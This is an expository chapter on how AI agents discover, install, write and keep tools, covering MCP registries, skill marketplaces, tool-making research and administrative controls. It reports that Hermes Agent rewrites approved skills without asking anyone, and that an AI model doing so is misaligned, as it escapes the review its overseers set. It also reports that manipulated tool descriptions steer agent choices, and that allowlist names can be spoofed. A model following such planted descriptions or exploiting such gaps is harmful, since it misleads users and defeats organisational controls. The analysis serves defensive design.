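On MCP-Universe, an agent that searched with SING beat one that had the right servers from the start. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller set of tools that SING picks for each subtask. On MCP-Atlas, however, searching scored 25 points lower than being given the servers. Also on MCP-Atlas, SING reduced the failures that began with a search missing the needed tool to 91, from 156 with MCP-Zero, but total failures fell only from 329 to 299. Many agents that now found a suitable tool used it wrongly or made a mistake later.

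Both studies tested agents on finding tools but left out most of the steps that follow. Shi and colleagues removed servers that needed a private workspace or a particular user's credentials, and they set up ordinary access tokens by hand. Their collection would therefore have excluded the server for the firm's bank account that the accounts assistant needed.

### From finding to installing

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated *containers*, lets agents take this next step. Its MCP gateway sits between an agent and the servers the agent uses. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* describes a feature that gives the agent tools for managing the gateway.

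Suppose a user wants help with a PostgreSQL database and the agent has no tool for it. The agent calls `mcp-find`, which searches Docker's catalogue by name and description. It picks the PostgreSQL server and calls `mcp-add`, and Docker's gateway installs the server and starts it in a container. If the server needs settings, such as the database's address, the agent supplies them with `mcp-config-set`. The gateway holds any credentials and passes them into the container. The new tools work in the same conversation, without a restart. The agent can remove the server with `mcp-remove`. An experimental tool called `code-mode` also lets the agent combine tools from several servers in a script.

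Servers that the agent adds last only for the session. The next session begins with the servers in the user's *profile*, the list the user set up. A bad choice therefore doesn't carry over, but a reviewer can't tell from the profile which servers the agent added in earlier sessions.

Docker labels the feature experimental but turns it on by default for anyone who connects an agent to its MCP Toolkit. A firm that put three servers in its profile may believe its agent can reach only those three, when it can reach the whole catalogue. One command turns the feature off. Docker builds, signs and maintains every server in the catalogue, so the agent is still choosing from a reviewed list, but Docker reviews the servers without knowing the firm's business.

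Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* describes a related feature of Docker Agent, the company's software for building and running agents. The agent searches for servers by keyword and enables one by its identifier. The servers run on other companies' machines, so the agent connects to them without installing anything. If a server uses OAuth, the common "sign in and allow access" procedure, the agent waits while the user is shown a sign-in page. If the user agrees, the tools become available at once and the agent continues with the original request. If the user closes the page, the agent gets an error that includes the reason.

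The sign-in gives a person the chance to refuse, but only for servers that require an account. The others are available as soon as the agent enables them. Docker Agent also keeps the sign-in tokens and reuses them in later runs, so the user may have to agree only once. And on the sign-in page, the user decides whether the agent may use an account with, say, Notion or Stripe, not whether it should use that service for the current task.

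Docker sets the list of remote servers in each release of the software, and a developer can narrow it to a few named servers or block individual ones. The list stays the same until the next update, but the companies that run the servers can change their code in the meantime. Docker advises developers to restrict the agent's other tools, such as those that write files or run commands, "so a misrouted server cannot exfiltrate data unnoticed".

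npm's *mcp-installer*, an early community tool, is an MCP server that installs other MCP servers. It has no curated catalogue and draws on npm and PyPI, the public registries where anyone can publish JavaScript and Python packages. In its example prompts, the user chooses the package and the agent installs it. One prompt asks Claude to install a file server and give it access to the user's Desktop folder. Another asks for the GitHub server and includes an access token. In both cases, a single line of chat adds a tool and grants a permission, two decisions that a firm might want different people to make.

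### The official MCP Registry

With so many places to look, agents and their developers need a common way to find out which tools exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched an official registry in September 2025, and described it in the launch announcement as the primary source of truth for publicly available MCP servers.

The registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code. Each entry is a `server.json` file with the server's unique name, a description, where to get it and how to run it. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the entry for version 1.2.0 of a weather server points to the npm package `weather-mcp`. For a remote server, the entry gives a web address instead. Anyone who installs from the registry therefore relies on both the registry's operator and whoever stores or runs the program.

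Names follow the pattern of web domains written backwards. The owner of example.com publishes under `com.example`, and a GitHub user publishes under `io.github.` followed by the username. Before accepting an entry, the registry checks that the publisher controls the name, through a GitHub login, a record in the domain's DNS settings or a check over the web. To publish for a GitHub organization, a person must also let the registry read their role in it, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to authentication. These checks establish who published an entry but don't show what the program does. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the services that build on it.

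The official registry is intended for those services, and the project doesn't expect an agent's harness to query it directly. Public *subregistries*, such as the marketplace inside a particular AI application, copy its entries, perhaps once an hour, and may add ratings or remove some entries. A company can run a private subregistry with only the servers it permits, plus internal ones that the official registry won't list. Because all of them can offer the same interface, a harness that works with one should work with the others. A developer can then let an agent search everything or only a short approved list by choosing which subregistry to connect it to.

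The official registry still seems to be in preview, with a warning that the project may make incompatible changes or reset its data. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, from April 2026, lists a general release as an idea without a target date. The timeline in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on November 24, includes the preview but no general release. According to Model Context Protocol's FAQ, publishers can't delete their entries, so an agent may well come across abandoned servers.

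The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes a standard through which agents would find tools, skills and other agents across many linked registries, much as search engines find web pages. The owner of each resource would describe it once, on the owner's website, and search services would index the description. Bu, Guha and Smith argue that installing each resource in advance can't work once there are thousands or millions of them.

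### OpenClaw and ClawHub

Open installation of skills is already common. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public skill registry. Outside authors submit skills, ClawHub checks them, and users or their agents search for and install the ones they want. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports that ClawHub offered about 64,000 skills in May 2026. LobeHub, another marketplace, had 288,000.

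ClawHub comes close to what Fei and colleagues hoped for, a large collection in which someone has probably already solved the agent's problem. Unlike Docker's catalogue, whose servers Docker builds itself, ClawHub distributes the work of strangers. Adding a tool may only change what an agent can run, but a skill also contains instructions that the agent reads and follows, so the skill's author influences how the agent works too.

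Agents can't read 64,000 skills to find the right one, so they depend on search. *SkillSeek* (2026) lets agents search collections of this size through an MCP server. It first picks 20 skills by comparing embeddings, then a second, larger model reads the query alongside each candidate and returns the best five. The index contains each skill's name, its description and four tags that a language model generated, but not the instructions in the body of SKILL.md, which the agent reads only after the search returns that skill.

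### Descriptions written for the ranking

This kind of search ranks tools largely by text that their own authors wrote, so authors who want more users can write that text to rank higher. This is a minor worry inside PayPal, where teams have little reason to compete to get an agent to choose their tools, but thousands of authors in an open registry do have a reason.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi tested how a skill's wording affects its rank, using a formula modelled on ClawHub's. The formula adds a score for shared words, a score for similar meaning and 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). If the logarithm is natural, an average skill with 579 downloads gains about 0.51 from popularity, and one with 10,000 gains 0.74. Because additional downloads soon add little, wording can still have a large effect on rank. When the researchers added a short text to a skill's file and gave the altered skill an average number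 of downloads, it outranked the baseline in 74% of cases.

The wording of a skill's description also affects which search result the agent chooses. The same researchers showed four models pairs of skills that differed only in their descriptions. The models picked the skill with the reworded description 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, had found even larger effects for tools. They took test cases in which a model needs one tool, added a copy of that tool with an edited description, and presented the pair in both orders. The first edit added a claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and an instruction to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then called the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When the edit said only that the tool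 was actively maintained, the figures were 79.7% and 18.6%. A tool with several edits combined was used about 12 times as often as the original. Most of the ten models were small, but the first edit had its largest effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

The order of the tools also affected which one the model called. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. If the harness presents tools to the model in ranked order, an author whose tool tops the search results may therefore benefit both from the tool being found and from it being listed first.

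In *ToolTweak* (2025), automatically rewording a tool's name and description raised its share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models favour some equivalent tools over others because of their names, descriptions or place in the list, even when nobody has tried to influence the choice.

In these experiments the competing tools were equally good, so the user lost nothing when the model preferred one. GPT-4.1's rate of correct calls stayed near 80% whichever tool it used. The results show that wording can determine which of two equally good tools a model picks, but not how often it would lead a model to pick a clearly worse one. But equivalent tools are probably common in a registry with tens of thousands of entries, and they can still differ in price, reliability and what their owners do with the data.

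A skill may not help even if its description matches the request. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared several skills for the same tasks. In one set-up, agents that used the skill ranked most relevant passed 14.5% of tasks, fewer than agents with no skill. Ranking the same candidates by how well they supported the specific operations in the task raised the pass rate to 20.3%, which was better than with no skill. Across the set-ups, this change raised the pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points.

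It would be hard to forbid tool authors from writing descriptions to rank higher, because much of what works is also good documentation. For instance, MCP's guidance recommends usage examples, which Faghih and colleagues found also increase a tool's use. Some proposed remedies therefore change the descriptions or the way a tool is chosen. *ToolTweak* reports that paraphrasing descriptions, or filtering out those with statistically unusual wording, made selections more even. *BiasBusters* recommends narrowing the list to relevant tools and then choosing one at random. This is fair to authors, but it ignores any real differences in quality among those tools, and the narrowing still depends on the descriptions.

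Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will be enough, since nothing guarantees that a tool's description matches what it does. They want agents to see records of how a tool has behaved in the past, collected by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents. ClawHub's download counts are a crude version of such a record, but they measure popularity, which the ranking helps to create. Bu, Guha and Smith would let search services weigh the publisher's identity, compliance information and patterns of use. None of these signals would help much with a new tool.

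A registry could also test each skill before listing it. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, point out that this means repeating the same kind of statistical test, on results that arrive one at a time, for authors who can resubmit. If a useless skill has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an author who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it in, assuming the tests are independent. Chettupalli and Dingari propose an admission test that stays valid under resubmission and early stopping, with a record that outsiders can check. The official MCP Registry won't run such a test for servers, because its charter excludes choosing between servers on behalf of users. That leaves the testing to subregistries, and each marketplace can decide whether to rank by evidence or by description.

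## The case for agents that write their own tools

An agent can find a tool in a registry only if somebody has already written and published it. Suppose a supplier sends the accounts assistant a yearly statement exported from an old bookkeeping program, with dates and amounts in fixed-width columns. The firm's catalogue has no tool for that format, and the public registries may not have one either. But a model that can program could write a short parser, check that the amounts add up to the total at the bottom of the file, and continue the job.

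Proponents of tool-writing agents generalise from cases like this one. Like the registry advocates, they doubt that anyone can plan for every task, but they would have the model write a tool when it needs one, because by then it can read the file. *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) also argues that writing tools makes a model more reliable. A model that reasons through each problem afresh is prone to random slips. If it first writes code for the general kind of problem, it has less to work out each time, and faulty code tends to produce error messages that the model can act on.

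The argument is stronger for tools that compute or convert something than for tools that need access to restricted systems. The accounts assistant could write its own parser, but it would need the firm's banking credentials as well as code to check whether a customer's payment has arrived. An agent also needs somewhere to run its code, so in practice proponents are arguing for giving agents a terminal or an interpreter and letting them build tools with it.

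### From single functions to growing libraries

Much of the later work builds on ideas from three research systems that appeared in May 2023. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. Their system, LATM, gave GPT-4 three solved examples of a task and asked for a Python function that solves all of them. If the function crashed, LATM returned the error to GPT-4, which tried again. GPT-4 then turned three more examples into unit tests (small automatic checks of a program), and LATM packaged these with the function as sample calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo then handled each new problem by translating it into a call to the function. For scheduling meetings, GPT-4 wrote code that finds the overlap between people's free times, so the cheaper model only had to extract those times from the problem. On six kinds of task,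 the pair did about as well as GPT-4 did when it filled both roles, at a much lower running cost.

Cai and colleagues also designed LATM to add tools as requests come in. A third model, the dispatcher, checks whether a stored tool fits a new request. If none does, a strong model or a person solves the request, and LATM saves these cases until it has enough examples for a new tool. The set of tools therefore depends on what users ask. LATM's quality check was fairly crude, because GPT-4 could correct the calls in the unit tests but not the function itself. A function that ran without crashing but gave wrong answers counted as a failed attempt.

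In CREATOR, Qian and colleagues had ChatGPT repair the tools it wrote. ChatGPT first writes a general function, such as a solver for any three equations with three unknowns, and then separately writes the code that calls the function for the problem at hand. An interpreter runs both, and if there is an error, ChatGPT reads the message and revises the function or the call. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ChatGPT answered 59.7% correctly this way, compared with 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program for each problem and could also correct its errors, and 43.0% when it had WolframAlpha, a ready-made calculation service. Most of CREATOR's lead over WolframAlpha therefore came from writing and repairing code, and only about 6 points came from writing the code as a general tool.

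Neither experiment shows what happens when an agent accumulates tools over a long period. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the video game Minecraft. Its agent, also called Voyager, proposes its own tasks and writes a program for each one. After every attempt, GPT-4 receives error messages and feedback from the game, such as how many planks are missing, and revises the program. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, Voyager stores the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description. For each later task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs, and new programs can call old ones.

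Wang and colleagues then put Voyager in a new world with no possessions. It made a golden sword after an average of 18 rounds of prompting with its library, compared with 30 without it. It made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts with the library and in two of three without it. AutoGPT, another agent, failed at all four test tasks without the library, but completed three of them at least once with it. These figures are rough because there were only three attempts per task. Still, AutoGPT's results suggest that a saved tool can be useful to an agent that did not write it.

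*CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built the tool library before the agent started any real task. GPT-4 wrote code to solve a varied sample of training problems. The system then threw out wrong solutions, rewrote the rest as general functions, checked them and removed duplicates. The toolsets, which covered questions about images, tables and mathematics, cost about $2,500 in total. To find a function, the model first guesses the name and documentation of a suitable one, much as MCP-Zero later had models describe the tool they lacked. Because CRAFT's tools are finished beforehand, someone could review them before any agent uses them, so the approach also appeals to advocates of reviewed tool sets.

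Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, starts with very few tools. Fei and colleagues explain that when it lacks one, it searches the web for code, copies GitHub repositories, sets up an environment for them and runs the resulting program. If the program works, Alita wraps it as an MCP server that other compatible agents can use. According to *Phronix* (2026), which describes a newer system of this kind, Alita answered 75.15% of questions correctly at the first attempt on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

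Alita's servers also raised the GAIA score of a simpler agent running GPT-4o from 27.9% to 33.9%. But Alita made those servers while working on GAIA itself, so they may help less with unfamiliar questions.

Fei and colleagues see Alita as complementing their own proposal. If the two were combined, an agent would first search for an existing tool, build one only if nothing fits, and then register the new tool for everyone else. A public registry would then contain tools that no person had written, and an agent searching it might not be able to tell which ones they were.

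### Live-SWE-agent and the library records

Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from November 2025, makes its own tools while doing ordinary software work. Xia, Wang and colleagues (*LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, 2025) built it on mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command shell. They changed two pieces of text and kept the program's loop the same.

The opening instructions told the agent that it could write its own tools in Python, that these need not be general, and that it should make at least a simple tool for editing files. A message added to the output of every command asked the agent to reflect on its steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help. To make a tool, the agent writes a script to a file through the shell, then runs it with another command. It can revise the script at any time.

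Many of the tools do what standard commands already do, but in a form that suits a language model better. For example, `sed` returns a success code even when it cannot find the text to replace, so an agent may proceed as if it had changed the file. The editing tool that the agent wrote prints a warning in that case. The agent's search tool skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches, which saves space in the context.

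The agent wrote a more specialised tool while working on Open Library, a project for cataloguing books. Libraries store catalogue records in a format called MARC, and some of the project's test records are binary files, which a model cannot read as text. The script, `marc_analyzer.py`, opens a MARC file, passes it to Open Library's parser and prints the fields related to language. It also prints the languages the parser extracted, or "NOT FOUND" if there were none. The agent could then compare a record's contents with the parser's output, and repeat the comparison after a repair.

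The designer of a general coding agent could hardly have planned this tool, because that would have meant foreseeing a fault in a library catalogue, the file format behind it and the fields that mattered. A ready-made MARC reader from a registry could have displayed the records, but not how Open Library's code interpreted them. The agent learned what it needed only by working on the issue, which Xia and colleagues give as a reason for not writing every tool at the start.

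A human programmer would probably call `marc_analyzer.py` a debugging script and delete it afterwards. It is the same kind of code as the rest of what a coding agent writes, and like programs run through `run_python`, it never appears in the harness's tool list. In a test on 50 problems, the agent wrote an average of 3.28 such tools per problem. At that rate, it would write about 1,640 over a benchmark of 500 problems.

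### The same agent with and without tool-making

Xia and colleagues tested Live-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent receives the project's code and a problem description, and tests check whether its changes solve the problem. The table compares its results with those of mini-SWE-agent, the same agent without the added text about tools. Costs are averages per problem.

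| Model | Solved without tool-making | Solved with tool-making | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

The gains were 16 to 24 more problems solved out of 500. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so luck could explain part of any one gain, but all four agents improved. The extra cost was small except with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where it was 21%. With GPT-5, tool-making saved a cent per problem, which Xia and colleagues attribute to tools that replaced long sequences of commands.

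Both versions of the agent had a shell and could write scripts, so the comparison shows the effect of encouraging an agent to make tools, not the effect of allowing it to.

Much of that effect may come from the message after each command. On a random 50 of the problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% with no mention of tools, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned them, and 76% with the message as well. Yet the message raised the number of tools per problem only from 2.92 to 3.28. Xia and colleagues believe the message reminds the agent to design tools for the particular issue. But it also includes a request to look back over the previous steps, which might help even an agent that makes no tools, and they did not test that. The sample was also small, and the full system's gain of 14 points on these 50 problems shrinks to 4.8 on all 500.

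Weak models can do worse when they try to make tools. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14%, while GPT-5's rose from 60% to 68%. GPT-5-Nano did not understand what the custom tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Xia and colleagues concluded that stronger models gain more from making tools, and expected the benefit to grow as models improved.

Live-SWE-agent, which makes its own tools, also performed about as well as SWE-agent, a program of nearly 7,000 lines with handcrafted tools for viewing and editing files. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 problems in four programming languages, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while SWE-agent solved 43.6% with the same model. The difference is only about 16 problems, but the result supports the more modest claim that an agent can start without handcrafted tools and do just as well.

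### Results with newer models

Newer models have overtaken all four in the table. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. With so few problems left, the benchmark is no longer much use for measuring the value of self-made tools.

Even before that, results with Claude Opus 4.5 were mixed. SourcePulse's project listing, *live-swe-agent by OpenAutoCoder*, gives Live-SWE-agent a score of 79.2% with this model. Willison cites 76.8% for the model in a test that allowed only a shell, which would put the tool-making agent 2.4 points ahead, though the two runs may have used different settings. But in April 2026 figures from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified*, a page that collects benchmark scores, mini-SWE-agent leads Live-SWE-agent by 76.2% to 74.6%. These scores give little support to the prediction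 that stronger models would gain more.

*AgentEvolver* (October 2026) compares a newer coding agent with and without "self-evolution" on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent solved 600 of the 731 problems (82.1%) with it and 578 (79.1%) without it. This 3-point gain is close to what Xia and colleagues found with weaker models on the easier benchmark. However, the self-evolving version received both an extra tool and an extra skill, so the comparison can't show how much either contributed. The analysis also lacked results for individual problems, which might have shown where new tools helped.

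Self-made tools may save effort more than they extend what an agent can do. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) used Live-SWE-agent's tool-making instructions with agents that repair security flaws. With two models, the agents converged five turns earlier than versions without tool-making. It concludes that new tools mainly make an agent more efficient, while lessons saved from earlier repairs do more to expand what it can repair. The small savings with GPT-5 fit this view, but the higher cost with Claude 4.5 Sonnet does not.

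Strong models may also need to revise their tools less often. In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), agents write tools for quantum simulations, then use them in a loop where they can edit the tools or add new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 edited a tool in only 6.0% of iterations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.2%, though the developers had expected frequent edits. Neither model wrote a new tool at that stage. Weaker models had to repair their tools more often because their first versions were worse. These results weaken the claim that tool-making has to be gradual, though a simulation is probably easier to plan for than a fault in unfamiliar software.

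### Temporary tools and kept tools

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end of each problem. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the agent reuses them mainly in later steps of the same issue. That suits `marc_analyzer.py`, which would be useless in a project unrelated to library records. Discarding a tool also removes any mistakes in it. But the agent has to write much the same editing tool again for the next problem, and Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools as skills.

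Keeping a tool makes more sense when the task will recur. The supplier in the earlier example will send another statement next year, and other users of the same bookkeeping program may send theirs. If the accounts assistant keeps its parser, it won't have to write and check a new one. *Phronix* stores executable tools for operations that always work the same way, and written skills for matters of judgement. The parser would be stored as a tool, and guidance on which discrepancies to raise with the supplier as a skill.

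Agents outside research already keep and revise what they write. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has more than 179,000 stars on GitHub, according to *Agentic Software* (2026). When it uses a skill and finds it lacking, it patches the skill without asking anyone. A skill that someone has read and approved may therefore contain different instructions a few days later under the same name.

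### Building and pruning a library

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, a system that manages the tools it keeps, from creation to removal. UCT answers questions about mathematics, science and images. While UCT works on a question, four things can happen to a tool.

1. **Selection.** When the agent needs a tool, it looks among a few core tools, such as web search and image cropping, and among the tools it has made before.
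2. **Creation.** If nothing fits, the agent issues a "build ticket" that summarises the situation and the requirements. A separate process then writes the tool and a test script for it. The separation keeps the long record of programming out of the agent's context.
3. **Refinement.** The system runs the tests in a sandbox, and a second model, the critic, reviews the code and suggests changes. The process repeats until the tool passes its tests and the critic approves it.
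4. **Reuse.** The system registers the tool together with its instructions, software requirements and test results. The agent returns to the question, and can call the same tool for later ones.

If UCT only added tools, its library would fill up with near-duplicates and become harder to search. Shen and colleagues therefore run a clean-up between working sessions, because doing it during a task would slow the agent down and might make it unstable. They write it as

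*M*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*M*ₜ ∪ *T*_gen | *L*)

where *M*ₜ is the current library, *T*_gen is the set of newly made tools, and *L* contains the usage logs and tool descriptions. The function Φ sorts the tools, merges similar ones, deletes duplicates, and drops those that agents rarely use or that often fail. If the accounts assistant had written separate parsers for three suppliers with the same bookkeeping program, this step might replace them with one.

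UCT built a library of 207 tools from a large collection of questions from the internet. Shen and colleagues tested it on 959 problems selected because they called for tools. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, an open model, answered 60.2% correctly by reasoning alone and 83.2% with UCT. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.4% to 73.4%. With the older methods CREATOR and CRAFT, the Qwen model scored 67.5% and 69.1%. A version with only a code interpreter, whose tools were untested and lasted for one turn, scored 49.2%, which is lower than the Qwen model's score without tools.

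The clean-up seems to have helped a good deal. With the Qwen model, UCT scored 77.3% without it and 83.2% with it, a difference of 57 problems. Agents used 93.1% of the library's 207 tools at least once during the test and 77.1% at least ten times, so few of them were made for a single question.

The critic's contribution is harder to judge. Shen and colleagues report a score of 69.1% for UCT without the critic, but CRAFT has the same overall score and the same separate scores for mathematics and science. They may have used CRAFT's results for this condition. If so, the 8-point gain they attribute to the critic reflects all the differences between the two systems.

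Some of UCT's lead over unaided reasoning must also come from its core tools, since an agent that can search the web has an advantage on general-knowledge questions even if it writes no tools of its own. This explanation works less well for mathematics, where the Qwen model rose from 57.0% to 90.3%. The selection of problems also favours agents with tools, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of questions.

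Scores like these show whether the agent solved its task, not whether its tools were sound. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) points out that a task may fail because of a misunderstood requirement, a badly specified interface, a bug or careless use of a good tool, and a single success rate does not distinguish these causes. An agent can also succeed with a faulty tool. If the accounts assistant's parser drops the minus sign from refunds, its totals will be correct until a supplier issues one. UCT's tests may miss such a fault, because the same model writes the tool and its tests in one pass and may make the same wrong assumption in both. *Tool-Genesis* adds that benchmarks rarely measure a tool library's reuse and upkeep together with the correctness of its code.

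Designers also disagree about which tools to keep. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system, TroVE, which counts how often its agent uses each function and periodically prunes the library. Frequency of use is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide for yearly work. A system that drops rarely used tools might delete the parser for the supplier's yearly statement after eleven months without use. The agent could write the parser again, but it would lose the corrections it had made the first time.

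A library like UCT's is also a tool inventory, but the agent writes it and nobody can read it in advance. Each entry has a description, code and test results, which is more information than the accounts department has about a remote `send_email`. A person could review the 207 tools after each clean-up in about three and a half hours at a minute each, or longer if they read the code. But the agent would already have used the new tools by then, and the next clean-up might merge or replace tools the person had approved.

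## The case for a reviewed tool set

UCT's agent uses its new tools before any person has read them. Advocates of a reviewed tool set want a person to approve each tool before the agent can use it. They object to letting the agent decide when a tool is ready, but they can still accept tools that came from a registry or that a model wrote.

The benefit is easiest to see after a mistake. Suppose the accounts assistant's parser drops the minus sign from refunds, and the firm overpays a supplier. If the assistant wrote the parser for that one statement and then discarded it, an investigator has to reconstruct the code from the session's log, and the assistant's next parser may have a different fault or none. If the assistant called version 3 of an approved parser, the investigator can run version 3 on the same statement, find the fault and look up every other total that version produced. The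 firm's records also show who approved the parser, and that person can withdraw it the same day.

All this depends on the approved program being the one that ran. A list of names can't ensure that, so advocates also want to allow only the approved version of the code. One method is to record the approved file's *hash*, a short string calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash almost certainly changes too, and the installer can refuse it. This works only if the firm has a copy of the program, so it can't cover a remote tool such as the vendor's `send_email`.

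### Treating skills like software packages

Programmers already review outside code in roughly this way, and Trent (2026) proposes extending the practice to skills in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*. A team keeps its skills in a code repository, where each change is reviewed. A table lists each skill's permitted tools and data, who may change it, its source and hash, its owner and the date of its last review. Before a skill can run, a reviewer who did not write it reads the whole folder, checks that the scripts match the stated purpose, and looks for hidden instructions, stored passwords and unexpected network connections. The team removes any skill without an owner and reviews unused skills every quarter.

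Trent considers a repository, a table and a checklist enough for a single team with fewer than ten skills. Larger organisations also have to look for skills that employees installed without telling anyone, and Trent recommends software that searches developers' machines for them. This implies that a list kept by hand will stop matching what agents can load. Trent writes as a practitioner and offers no measurements of how well these recommendations work.

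### Registries that offer only approved servers

A private registry can let an agent find and install tools while a person controls which ones are added. JFrog, whose software stores and distributes other programs, sells such a registry. JFrog's *Manage MCPs via Agents* explains that when a user asks the agent which MCP servers are available, the agent receives only those that an administrator has approved for the current project. If the user asks for one, JFrog's gateway installs it and the agent can use its tools immediately. The administrator can also allow or deny individual tools on an approved server.

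For the user, this works much like Docker's gateway. But Docker chooses the servers in its catalogue for everyone, while JFrog's customers choose their own for each project. The accounts department could have a banking server that the engineers never see. If an employee moves to a project that does not permit a server they have installed, the agent asks for confirmation before removing it.

JFrog also keeps credentials out of the chat. When a server needs a password or an access token, the agent gives the user a command to run in a terminal. An administrator decides whether the tool is acceptable, and the user separately decides whether to give it a credential, whereas npm's mcp-installer combines the two decisions.

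### What Claude Code's settings block

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets anyone who runs it connect any MCP server. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, the company checks servers against its criteria before listing them in its directory, but it doesn't audit their security. An administrator can limit which servers users connect through *managed settings*, which override users' own settings.

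Some of these settings concern *plugins*, bundles that can contain skills, MCP servers, specialised agents and *hooks* (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points). A *marketplace* is a catalogue of plugins. The table shows how the main settings worked in late November 2026.

| Setting | What Claude Code blocks | What still loads |
|---|---|---|
| `managed-mcp.json` | MCP servers outside this file, including those from plugins | Servers from another managed setting, and those that the app running the session registers |
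| `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | Servers that users or plugins add and that match no approved entry | The organisation's own servers and built-in ones |
| `strictKnownMarketplaces` | Adding an unlisted marketplace, or installing or updating plugins from one | Plugins from listed marketplaces |
| `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` | Skills, agents, hooks and MCP servers from a user's or project's own files | Built-in ones, the organisation's own, and those from installed plugins |

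A firm that wants a closed list of skills needs both plugin settings, because an employee could still install a plugin from any marketplace under `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` alone, or copy a skill into a local folder under `strictKnownMarketplaces` alone. An administrator can also tie a marketplace to one labelled release, such as `v2.0`, and Anthropic says Claude Code then refuses the same marketplace under any other label.

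The allowlist for MCP servers can be much weaker than it looks, depending on how the administrator fills it in. An entry can specify a server's name, its web address or the command that starts it. The user picks the name, so if the firm approves the name `bank`, an employee can connect any server and call it `bank`. Anthropic warns that a name entry "is not a security control". An address or a command is harder to fake. But for a command entry, Claude Code compares only the command and its arguments. It ignores the accompanying environment variables, some of which can change which code loads at startup.

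The rules also depend on the version of Claude Code. Since version 2.1.259, it no longer checks most servers in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist. If a firm used the allowlist to block one of those servers, the server starts loading after the update without notice. Reviewing a tool list therefore includes reviewing changes to the program that enforces it.

Anthropic can also deliver many of these settings from its own servers. Only an organisation's owners can change them there, and Anthropic says they apply to every user, so the accounts department and the engineers would share one list. Administrators who want different lists for different groups can put separate files on their machines.

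Other companies have adopted similar controls. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a control also called `strictKnownMarketplaces` for its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, and the code editor VS Code.

The settings in the table limit which tools Claude Code can reach and load. They don't apply to programs that Claude writes during a task and runs in the shell, which are instead subject to Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox. A firm can therefore approve every server and skill by hand and still have an agent that makes its own tools.

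### Tools written before deployment

Amazon has tried a middle course, in which a model writes the tools but people decide when the live agent gets them. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on the docks where packages leave a fulfilment centre. The agent follows a written decision tree with 44 checks and 19 possible actions, from rerouting packages to shutting down equipment. In the first version, a main agent passed each check to a sub-agent, which wrote new code to query the centre's data. A complex alarm could take more than 100 rounds with the model, most of them spent turning the same instructions into the same queries.

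In the new version, a pipeline makes one tool for each check before the agent goes live.

1. A sub-agent works through three sample cases using the live data systems. The record of its work shows details that the procedure leaves out, such as field names and data types.
2. A second model, the tool-maker, reads the procedure and the record and writes a tool. The tool takes a warehouse, a time and some context, and returns true, false or "no data", along with the value it observed and an explanation.
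3. The pipeline runs the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers. Amazon's experts had specified the logic that produced those answers.
4. If the tool gets any of them wrong, a model diagnoses the failures and the tool-maker rewrites the tool. This can happen up to three times, and the pipeline keeps the best version.

Kujanpää and colleagues then tested the tools on separate cases, about 180 for each check, and counted a tool as correct only if it got every case right. On average, 94.5% of tools passed. The figure fell to 89.3% without the sample records, to 84.9% without the rewriting, and to 75.7% when the tool-maker had only the written procedure.

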